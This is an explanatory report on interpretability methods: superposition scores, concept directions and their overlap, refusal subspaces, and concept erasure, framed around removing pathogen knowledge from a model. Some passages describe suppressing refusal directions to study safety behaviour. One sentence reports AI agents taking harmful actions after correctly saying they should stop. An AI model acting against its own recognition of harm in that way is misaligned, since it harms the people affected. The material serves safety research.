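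Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the dictionary's strengths into one score for a layer. They run the model on many inputs and add up each feature's strength. Dividing by the total for all features gives each feature's share, p. They then calculate the entropy of the shares, H, which is high when many features have similar shares and low when a few dominate:

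H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

effective features, F = e^H

superposition score = F ÷ number of neurons

Suppose three features have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each contributes 0.347 to the entropy, for a total of 1.04, so F is e^1.04, or about 2.83. If the shares were equal, F would be exactly 3. In a layer with two neurons, the score would be 2.83 ÷ 2 = 1.41.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. A score above 1 would then mean that features must overlap. But the calculation uses only the features' strengths, not their directions. The three features above would score the same whether they were perpendicular or nearly parallel, so a score below 1 does not rule out overlap.

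The researchers first tested the measure on 100 toy networks that each squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons. The scores from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with scores calculated directly from the known weights. They then tried it on networks whose features they did not know:

- **Sorting and reversing sequences.** Small networks used about 10 effective features for sorting and 12 for reversing. When the researchers compressed the networks below those numbers, performance collapsed and the score did not rise above 1. This fits the toy model, because such tasks probably need most of their features on every input.
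- **Dropout.** Switching off random neurons during training reduced the number of effective features by up to half. The researchers suggest that each feature needed backup neurons, which left room for fewer features.
- **Learning a rule.** A network trained on modular arithmetic lost many effective features just as it stopped memorising answers and began to generalise.
- **A small language model.** In an early layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 dictionary features were active. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in one place and about 10,000, or 20 per neuron, in another.

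Elhage and colleagues also tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause errors. The last column of the table above shows the proposed mechanism. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference all shifts one reading in the same direction. In their toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. If superposition is the cause, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition.

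Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of training against attacks depends on the network and the task. In image classifiers that distinguished only two classes, this training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. These results are evidence against a universal link between shared directions and vulnerability, but they don't rule one out, because the number of effective features can rise without any increase in overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody yet knows how common this is in large networks.

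### Does the score reflect what the model learned?

The number of effective features, F, depends on how the dictionary divides up the activations. If a larger dictionary splits the feature with a share of 0.5 into two features with 0.25 each, F rises from 2.83 to 4, although the model has not changed. Bereska and colleagues found that the number kept growing with dictionary size under a weak penalty but levelled off under a stronger one. They recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings.

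A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders can find seemingly meaningful features in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. They then scored a sample of the features using automated descriptions. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance.

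The likely reason is that text is already sparse. Any particular word is absent from most sentences, and even random layers preserve some of that sparsity. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, a difference the standard scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues did not test the number of effective features, but that number comes from the same kind of dictionary, so a developer should also measure it in a randomised copy of the model before attributing a high value to learning.

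Dictionaries can still capture some of what a model has learned. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used dictionary features to reconstruct chess positions from a network's activations. The features scored 0.85 for a network trained on chess games and 0.01 for a random network. Chess allows a stricter test than ordinary text because researchers know exactly what the board looks like.

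### A whole-layer score and one safety concept

A whole-layer score can help the developer compare two training methods or choose which layer to edit, if the dictionaries have the same settings. But it provides very little information about pathogens. For example, a layer might have 5,600 effective features, one of which represents pathogens and has a thousandth of the total strength. If the developer removed that feature and nothing else changed, F would rise by about 4, because the remaining shares would be slightly more even. The score would be almost the same if the removal also damaged a single immunology feature.

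To learn about one concept, the developer would need that concept's direction to find the features that overlap with it most, but a dictionary may not contain that direction. Shi and colleagues tested two common types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them for the most frequent features. Detailed knowledge of a dangerous virus is rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary is especially likely to miss the features that represent it.

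## Overlap between concept directions

A developer whose dictionary has no feature for pathogens can estimate a direction for them from example texts. The same procedure gives a direction for immunology, and the angle between the two directions is a simple measure of how much they overlap. That angle depends on how the developer estimates the directions and which coordinates the model uses, and some concepts need more than one direction.

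### Three ways to find a direction

The common methods for finding a concept direction all start with activations from two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without it. The simplest method subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, which gives the difference of means. Another trains a probe and uses its weights. A third computes the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. If the texts are matched in pairs, taking the principal component of the differences in activations within each pair cancels whatever the two texts share.

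These methods can disagree even when each works perfectly. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is the prompt's length, plus 1 if the prompt is harmful, and the second is the length alone. Length varies widely and is unrelated to whether the prompt is harmful.

| Method | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | Harmful prompts average 1 more on the first number and the same on the second |
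| Probe weights | (1, −1) | Subtracting the second number from the first leaves only harm |
| Principal component | about (1, 1) | Length varies most, and it moves both numbers together |

The difference of means is 45° from each of the others, and the probe's direction is perpendicular to the principal component. The right choice depends on whether the purpose is to measure harm or to change it. The probe reads harm exactly, but adding its direction to an activation would also lower the second number, as if the prompt were shorter. Adding the difference of means changes harm without changing prompt length. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular, and that they have to be close only if both vectors have a norm near 1.

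*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured the angles between such directions in 12 small models. The difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts was 9° on average from a direction optimised to separate them, and 82° from the leading principal component of the harmless prompts.

The choice of tokens mattered far more than the choice between the two supervised methods. In four models trained to follow instructions, Llorente-Saguer compared directions computed from the last token with directions computed from the highest value each activation component reached anywhere in the prompt. The two directions were about 73° apart at the same layer, but each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's type of activation, with scores of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. More than one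 direction can therefore detect a concept very accurately, and an angle measured from one may not hold for the others.

### Cosine similarity and chance

The cosine of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For two random directions in a space with n dimensions, the cosine has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/n, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) explains. Its typical size is therefore 1/√n. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with about 8 billion weights, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031.

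A cosine of 0.05 between two concept directions would be unlikely to arise by chance in that space, but deleting one direction would remove only 0.25% of the other's squared length. A developer can use the chance level to judge whether an overlap is real, but needs another measure to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

This baseline can also be too low, because the calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely. Activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone, which *Concepts Whisper* (2026) calls anisotropy. If the activations varied about equally along 100 dimensions and hardly at all along the rest, directions for unrelated concepts would typically have a cosine of about 0.1. A developer can get a more realistic baseline by shuffling the labels on the example texts and estimating the directions again.

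Errors in estimating concept directions can make the measured overlap too small. Suppose the true cosine between two concepts is 0.5, but each estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.8 with the true one. If the errors are independent, the measured cosine will be about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. A developer who estimates the directions from only a few example texts could easily underestimate the overlap between, for example, pathogens and immunology.

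### Whitening and the causal inner product

The ordinary cosine also depends on coordinates that are partly arbitrary. To choose the next token, a model takes the dot product of its final activation with each vocabulary token's output vector, and a larger dot product makes that token more likely. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that multiplying all the output vectors by any invertible matrix and applying the matching inverse change to the activations leaves the probabilities unchanged.

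The angles between output vectors can change, however. If two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a matrix that leaves the first as it is and turns the second into (1, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.71. The two versions of the model would produce exactly the same text, but the concepts would look unrelated before the change and heavily entangled after it.

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a way around this problem in 2024. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises their approach, which relies on *causally separable* concepts, meaning concepts that can vary freely in the output. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female and English or French. The direction for a concept is the difference between the output vectors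 of words that differ only in that concept, such as "queen" minus "king". The approach replaces the dot product with a *causal inner product*, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular.

Park and colleagues' version uses the covariance matrix Σ of the output vectors, which records how the numbers in those vectors vary together across the vocabulary:

causal inner product of u and v = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

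*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent procedure called whitening. The researcher multiplies every vector by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the vocabulary equal variance in all directions, then takes the ordinary dot product. Changing the coordinates changes Σ too, and the two changes cancel. If the vocabulary in the example above had equal variance in both directions before the coordinates changed, the whitened cosine is 0 in both versions of the model.

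Whitening removes the arbitrariness, but a whitened cosine near 0 is weak evidence that a model has learned to represent two concepts separately. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. When they whitened random output vectors from an untrained model, they found the same geometry as in the trained one. A large whitened cosine is more informative, because chance would rarely produce it.

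The practical benefit is also uncertain. *Concepts Whisper* tested 17 models and found that using the causal geometry did not measurably improve the transfer of concepts between languages. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly perpendicular by the ordinary measure too, although nothing in the training objective requires it.

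How much the coordinates matter also depends on where in the model a researcher measures. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, compares vectors called queries and keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that stretching the keys and compensating in the queries leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the angle between two keys is little guide to that behaviour. The same change does not affect the running activation that passes between layers, where most studies of safety concepts measure. Yao and colleagues add that rotation and uniform scaling preserve a cosine but uneven stretching does not. Uneven stretching also changes a difference of means and a probe's weights differently, so a cosine between the two needs particular care.

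### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a single line. Models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, which takes two dimensions. Researchers can compare two such concepts by measuring the *principal angles* between their subspaces, the planes or higher-dimensional equivalents they occupy. The smallest principal angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is between the closest pair perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

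In practice, a researcher describes each subspace with k perpendicular directions of length 1, places them in the columns of a matrix, B for one concept and C for the other, and computes the singular values of BᵀC. These are the cosines of the principal angles. Averaging their squares gives an overlap score:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) ÷ k

The overlap score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two planes that share one line but are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0° and 90°, so their score is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

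Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. This is because the squared entries of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so on average a random direction has k/d of its squared length inside any k of the d dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is 0.0005 for planes but about 0.1 for 400-dimensional subspaces, so an overlap of 0.1 would be striking between planes but expected by chance between the larger subspaces.

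### How much different kinds of refusal share

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used this score to test whether a model refuses different kinds of request in the same way. They prompted ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with example requests to generate 100 requests in each of five categories: violence and other harm, copyright, explicit sexual content, deception, and other policy violations. For each request, they took the difference between the model's activations when it was instructed to comply and when it was instructed to follow safety policies. They used the top two principal components of these differences as the category's subspace.

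All the categories involve the same choice between refusing and complying, which could make them look alike. The researchers therefore removed the two components that best tracked this choice and measured the overlap again. They also checked how stable each subspace was by re-estimating it from resampled prompts.

| Model | Overlap between categories | Overlap after removing the shared choice | Overlap of a category with its own re-estimate | Chance |
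|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.402 | 0.0006 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.0005 |

The categories overlap hundreds of times more than chance in all three models. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the shared choice makes the categories look more similar than they are, but their averages support this only for Llama. Removing that choice slightly raised the overlap in the other two models.

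In Mistral, a category overlaps with other categories about as much as with a new estimate of itself. The categories may really share a subspace in that model, or the prompts may be too few to estimate each one reliably. The comparison is rough because the re-estimates come from a single layer, while the other scores are averages over the last 12 layers.

On harmful requests from existing test sets, the overlap depended heavily on the model. Disinformation and hate speech had an overlap of 0.44 in Llama, 0.00 in Gemma and 0.01 in Mistral. Illegal goods and a general category of illegal requests had an overlap of 0.42 in Llama, 0.68 in Gemma and 0.32 in Mistral. A developer therefore can't assume that overlap measured in one model will be similar in another.

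The study also covered sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Subspaces for related factual subjects, such as mathematics and science, overlapped more than those for facts and opinions did. But the researchers compared categories only within refusal or within sycophancy, so they did not measure how much the two concepts overlap.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Harmfulness and refusal are likely candidates for entanglement, because a model has to detect that a request is harmful before it can refuse for that reason. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each concept in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Like Sharma, Wollschläger and their colleagues, they suppressed refusal in some experiments to measure it.

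The cosine between the recognition and refusal directions was about −0.9 in early layers and close to chance level in deep ones. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a reflex that links recognition to refusal in early layers, with the two separating in later layers.

The strongly negative cosines may be partly a product of the method. Let N be the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts when the model runs normally, and H the same difference when refusal is suppressed. The recognition direction approximately follows H, while the refusal direction approximately follows N − H. Subtracting H lowers the cosine between the two directions. If N and H were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between H and N − H would be −0.71, even if the model didn't represent recognition and refusal as opposites. The values near 0 in deep layers are harder to explain this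 way.

Llorente-Saguer's results suggest more overlap. Of the two directions that were 73° apart, one comes from the last token, which many researchers use to find a refusal direction, and the other comes from the content of the prompt. Their cosine similarity is about 0.3, far above chance. The two studies used different models and different ways of estimating the directions, so they don't show how much recognition and refusal overlap in general.

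Recognizing a prompt as harmful can lead a model to refuse it even where the recognition and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. Wu and colleagues strengthened the recognition direction while models answered 100 ambiguous prompts. They counted how often the models classified a prompt as harmful, and how often they refused in those cases.

| Model | Prompts read as harmful, before | Prompts read as harmful, after | Refusals among the harmful readings, after |
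|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

In Mistral and Qwen, changing what the model recognised almost always changed what it did. Llama, however, usually continued with a dark or harmful answer and added a warning. Recognition without refusal also appears in ordinary use. *SEAM* (2026) found that for 81 to 89% of the harmful actions taken by AI agents operating computers, the agents had correctly answered "stop" when asked beforehand.

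### Does safety have its own subspace?

If everything a model learned in safety training occupied its own subspace, a developer could protect that subspace during later training and change the rest freely. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) looks for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. It compares the weight changes from three kinds of training: the original alignment training, further training on mathematics problems, and further training on harmful answers.

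For each change, the researchers kept the fewest leading directions that accounted for a chosen share of its total size, so the subspaces could have different numbers of dimensions. They divided the sum of squared cosines by the smaller number of dimensions, which makes the chance level the larger number divided by d.

If a model has a safety subspace, alignment training and harmful training should overlap heavily, since they push the model's safety in opposite directions. All the pairs of training types overlapped more than chance, but the largest overlap was often between mathematics and harmful training. In models the researchers had trained specifically for safety, the largest overlap was between mathematics and safety training. Removing the main alignment directions from an update trained on both mathematics and harmful examples reduced mathematical accuracy along with harmfulness.

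Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations. They compared mathematics prompts with two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 from each. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics.

This is good evidence against a safety subspace among the directions that dominate training or activations, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one. Llorente-Saguer's harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the leading component of harmless prompts, yet it separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. A comparison of dominant subspaces could easily miss a direction like that, which accounts for little of the total variation. So a pathogen direction might be easy for the developer to read even though pathogens and immunology share most of their dominant directions.

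### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

An angle describes one layer, but later layers can link directions that are perpendicular there. Suppose a is the reading along a harm direction and b the reading along a perpendicular refusal direction. A later layer might compute:

new b = b + ReLU(a − 1)

If a is 3 and b is 1, the new b is 3. Deleting the harm direction sets a to 0 and lowers the new b to 1. Deleting the refusal direction leaves a unchanged, so a affects b but b doesn't affect a. The effect also depends on the text. On a mild prompt where a is 0.5, the ReLU step gives 0, so deleting the harm direction doesn't change b. A developer who tested the deletion only on mild prompts would wrongly conclude that the two concepts were independent.

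Wollschläger and colleagues propose a standard called *representational independence*, which is stricter than requiring two directions to be perpendicular. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined. They measured these cosines at the last token of 128 harmful instructions. The perpendicular refusal directions described earlier fail this test, but in Gemma 2 2B they also found a pair that barely affected each other. They then found several directions that were nearly independent of one another and still influenced refusal, although the later ones had less influence.

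This standard captures effects that pass through nonlinear layers, which the angle between two directions cannot. It still covers only the prompts and token positions a researcher tests, so two directions could meet the standard on harmful instructions but interact on a biology lesson.

Sharma and colleagues found that suppressing one category of refusal changed the model's preference for refusing almost as much in the other categories as in the target. In Gemma-2-9B, the average change on a logarithmic scale was 4.7 in the other categories and 5.0 in the target, compared with 0.025 when they suppressed random subspaces. Some of the influence was also one-way, since suppressing the deception category greatly weakened refusal of sexual and violent requests, but suppressing those categories had little effect on refusal of deceptive requests.

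Cosine and overlap scores cannot represent this difference because they are the same from A to B as from B to A. Sharma and colleagues found that overlap correlated with effect size at only 0.16 to 0.43 in the three smaller models. They suggest that a category affects others more when its subspace lies close to the directions that track the choice between refusing and complying. Their main results fit this explanation, but in one analysis of larger models, with up to 70 billion weights, effects were stronger at larger angles in several cases. It is therefore still unclear what determines the direction of influence. A developer has to test the influence in each direction separately, since removing pathogen knowledge could damage immunology knowledge even if removing immunology knowledge would leave pathogen knowledge intact.

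## Erasing a concept and measuring what goes with it

*Concept erasure* directly tests what a model would lose if one of two concepts were gone, which overlap scores don't measure. It alters activations so that a given kind of classifier can no longer detect the concept in them. A researcher erases the concept, trains new probes to confirm that it is gone, and measures what else was lost. A crude eraser also destroys unrelated information, and a researcher could mistake that damage for entanglement.

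### Iterative nullspace projection

Early erasers deleted a single direction, which often left the concept readable because other directions also carried part of it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the deletion:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses. This is called projecting onto the probe's nullspace.
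3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

Each round removes one dimension for a yes-or-no concept and more for a concept with many values, so the total can grow large. Twenty rounds aimed at parts of speech removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT, an early Google model that predicts missing words. A probe could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing.

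Much of this deletion is unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed gender from word representations with a single projection along the difference of means. This projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and did less to change which words were close to each other.

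### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear erasure is complete, meaning no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. This is because, for the usual convex measures of error, a linear classifier can't do better on average than it would if each activation were replaced by the average for its concept value. If those averages are all the same, the classifier can't distinguish the values.

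Many erasers satisfy this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W whitens the activations, giving them equal variance in all directions. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that varies with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts that part from the original activation. It needs only averages and covariances, so there is no probe to train.

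Earlier erasers used perpendicular projections, which move each activation to the nearest point in the space perpendicular to the deleted direction. But erasure only requires cancelling the differences between the groups' averages, so the results can lie outside that space. LEACE uses the correlations among an activation's numbers to move activations a shorter distance on average.

### A case with two variables

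Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Both are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The concept depends only on x₁; for example, it is present whenever x₁ is positive. Because x₂ tends to rise with x₁, the groups with and without the concept differ on both numbers, and the difference of their means points along (1, 0.6). LEACE gives:

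x′ = x − x₁(1, 0.6) = (0, x₂ − 0.6x₁)

It deletes x₁ and subtracts from x₂ the part that x₁ predicts. This leaves x₂ with a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The mean squared change is 1² + 0.6² = 1.36. Projecting out the mean-difference direction instead removes all the variance along it, which is (1 + 0.36 + 0.72) ÷ 1.36 = 1.53.

| Eraser | What remains | Mean squared change | Can a linear probe still read the concept? |
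|---|---|---|---|
| Delete x₁ only | (0, x₂) | 1.00 | Yes, from x₂ |
| LEACE | (0, x₂ − 0.6x₁) | 1.36 | No |
| Project out the mean difference | (−0.44, 0.74) × (x₂ − 0.6x₁) | 1.53 | No |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2.00 | No |

Nullspace projection does worst here. Its first probe uses only x₁, so the first projection leaves x₂ untouched. The next probe can still predict the concept from x₂, so the method deletes x₂ as well.

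LEACE and the mean-difference projection both keep x₂ − 0.6x₁, so a newly trained linear probe could do equally well on the output of either method. LEACE's smaller change matters when the rest of the model has to use the altered activation without retraining.

In this example, x₁ and x₂ lie on perpendicular axes, so their cosine is 0. Erasing the concept still removes 36% of x₂'s variance, because the two are correlated in the data. The result of an erasure test therefore depends on the texts as well as the model. If a developer's texts about pathogens are mostly immunology lessons, erasing the pathogen concept will appear to damage immunology more than it would with a balanced collection.

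The loss can be small in practice. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, and a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to find out which information a model relies on. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's activations with nullspace projection, passed the result to the part of the model that predicts words, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Accuracy could fall just because the activations had lost too many dimensions, so as a control they deleted the same number of random directions.

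Before any deletion, BERT identified about 94% of the words, which were visible in its input.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word accuracy after deleting the property | Word accuracy after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
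| Type of named entity | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |

The evidence that BERT uses a property is clearest for parts of speech, where deleting the property did far more damage than deleting random directions. For grammatical roles, deleting random directions did almost as much damage as deleting the property, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. A probe could identify the starts of phrases well, but deleting that information did no harm, so BERT apparently did not use it at this stage.

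Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct property labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction step. If the deletion had removed only the property, this should have restored the accuracy. It did for broad parts of speech, but accuracy for grammatical roles reached only 74%, which suggests that the deletion had removed other information too.

The choice of eraser can change the conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test one layer at a time, nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE, which removed only 17 dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also replaces nullspace projection with more precise erasers, because if accuracy falls after an imprecise erasure, it is impossible to tell which lost information caused the fall.

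### Do probes remove the wrong features?

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that a probe may not isolate the concept. They prove that a probe can give weight to the task's features even when the concept and the task have separate features and the concept's own features identify it perfectly. The probe is trained to keep the examples nearest its boundary as far from it as possible. If the task's features happen to agree with the concept on those examples, using them pushes the examples further from the boundary. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the task's features, and later rounds of deletion can't repair them.

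To test this, the researchers trained classifiers that did not use the concept at all, so a precise eraser should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Nullspace projection reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever the task and concept labels were correlated. Two classifiers for Twitter posts fell below 60% accuracy. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that all three relied on the concept.

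Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a test with artificial text, where the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier had already become more sensitive to the concept when its accuracy began to fall. The random-direction control doesn't help much either, because random directions are unlikely to target features that correlate with the concept.

LEACE answers part of the objection because it doesn't depend on a probe's choice of features and avoids the repeated deletions that can destroy everything. But it still removes any part of the other features that the concept linearly predicts, as the two-variable case shows.

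Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that earlier criticism covered only linear removal, and propose measuring the damage for each method. They train separate probes on data in which the target property and another property are uncorrelated, then compute two scores:

completeness = 1 − [k ÷ (k − 1)] × distance between the target probe's answer and an even guess

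selectivity = 1 − (change in the other probe's answer ÷ largest possible change)

Here k is the number of values the target property can take, and distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. Suppose that after an erasure the target probe gives 70% to one of two values and 30% to the other. The distance from an even split is 0.2, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the other probe's probabilities move from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, selectivity is 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is 0.72 in this example. An eraser that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness reduces its reliability.

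Canby and colleagues tested several intervention methods on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. No method was reliable at every layer, and removing a property was much less reliable than replacing its value with another. Their reply is therefore a stronger defense of interventions in general than of erasure.

A developer can use a simpler check from Kumar and colleagues, which is to train an immunology classifier only on texts that don't mention pathogens. If erasing the pathogen concept lowers that classifier's accuracy, the erasure has removed information the classifier used to recognize immunology.

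### Nonlinear leakage

Some classifiers can detect a concept even when the groups with and without it have equal average activations. If half of one group's activations are −1 and half are 1, while the other group's are all 0, both groups average 0, but a classifier that ignores the sign can separate them perfectly. A model's later layers could likewise detect a concept that LEACE has hidden from linear probes.

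Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) target this kind of leakage in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They measure dependence by looking for smooth functions of the activation whose outputs correlate with functions of the concept. If the family of functions is rich enough, this measure is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce this dependence while preserving other information.

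After each round, the researchers record how accurately classifiers can predict the concept and perform a useful task. Plotting the two accuracies against each other gives a *utility-erasure curve*. On biographies labelled with gender and 28 occupations, the best earlier eraser left gender accuracy 14 percentage points above chance in a BERT model trained to predict occupations, and 8 points above chance in ordinary BERT. Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to chance in both models, but somewhat lowered occupation accuracy.

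*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder to reduce that loss of occupation accuracy. One network turns an activation into a new representation, and another rebuilds the activation from that representation and the gender label. Because the second network receives the label, the representation doesn't need to contain gender, and training penalises any dependence between the two. The table compares occupation accuracy at similar levels of gender leakage.

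| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Occupation accuracy with the autoencoder | Occupation accuracy with Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

In BERT, the autoencoder kept 13 points more occupation accuracy than the better version of Obliviator, even though that version used occupation labels and the autoencoder did not. Much of the loss under Obliviator therefore came from the eraser, not from entanglement between gender and occupation. Even the best eraser's loss is only an upper limit on the loss that erasure makes unavoidable. The leakage figures are lower limits on the gender information that remains, because a stronger classifier might still detect gender where these classifiers could not.

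Comparisons between models are more informative when the eraser and the classifiers stay the same. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more occupation accuracy in DeepSeek and Llama than in BERT and GPT-2. They think this is because more capable models separate gender and occupation better. But the activations of DeepSeek and Llama also have more dimensions, which could explain the difference too.

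### How much loss is unavoidable

Better erasers can't eliminate the cost when the concept and the task are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove this for a task and a concept that each have two values. Let β be the share of examples with the concept that also have the task label, minus the same share among examples without the concept. The argument has three steps:

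1. Suppose a linear score for the task averages d higher for examples with the task label than for those without it, and the concept makes no further difference to the average.
2. Examples with the concept have the task label more often, by β, so their average score is higher by βd.
3. Complete linear erasure requires the two averages to be equal, so βd = 0. If β is not 0, then d must be 0, and the score's average no longer distinguishes the task labels.

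An eraser therefore has to either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept readable among examples with the same task label. He et al. prove a similar result for nonlinear erasure.

Their main example is the diagnosis of a collapsed lung from chest X-rays, where the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one, so β is 0.77. Suppose that before erasure a linear score ranks an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without it 95% of the time, regardless of tubes. Under their simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed scores, this accuracy falls to 65% after erasure for pairs in which only the X-ray with the collapsed lung shows a tube. These are 39% of all pairs, so overall accuracy falls to about 83%.

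He et al. propose erasing only the differences that the concept makes among examples with the same task label. In the chest X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost on the diagnosis. If x₂ is the task in the two-variable case, this gives (0.6x₂, x₂), which preserves x₂ completely. However, a classifier can still guess the concept from the task. The developer would compare immunology texts that discuss pathogens with immunology texts that don't, do the same for other subjects, and remove only those differences. The model would keep more immunology, but a classifier could still use the subject of a text, as represented in the activations, to guess whether it discusses pathogens.

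*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a more general limit, measured in bits of information. It assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that each one belongs to only one value of the concept. After perfect erasure, the information that remains about the original activation X is at most:

H(X | A) = H(X) − I(X; A)

H(X) is the total information in the activation, and I(X; A) is its information about the concept A. If an activation is equally likely to represent a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse or a male surgeon, it holds 2 bits. Gender accounts for 1 bit, so at most 1 bit can remain after erasing gender.

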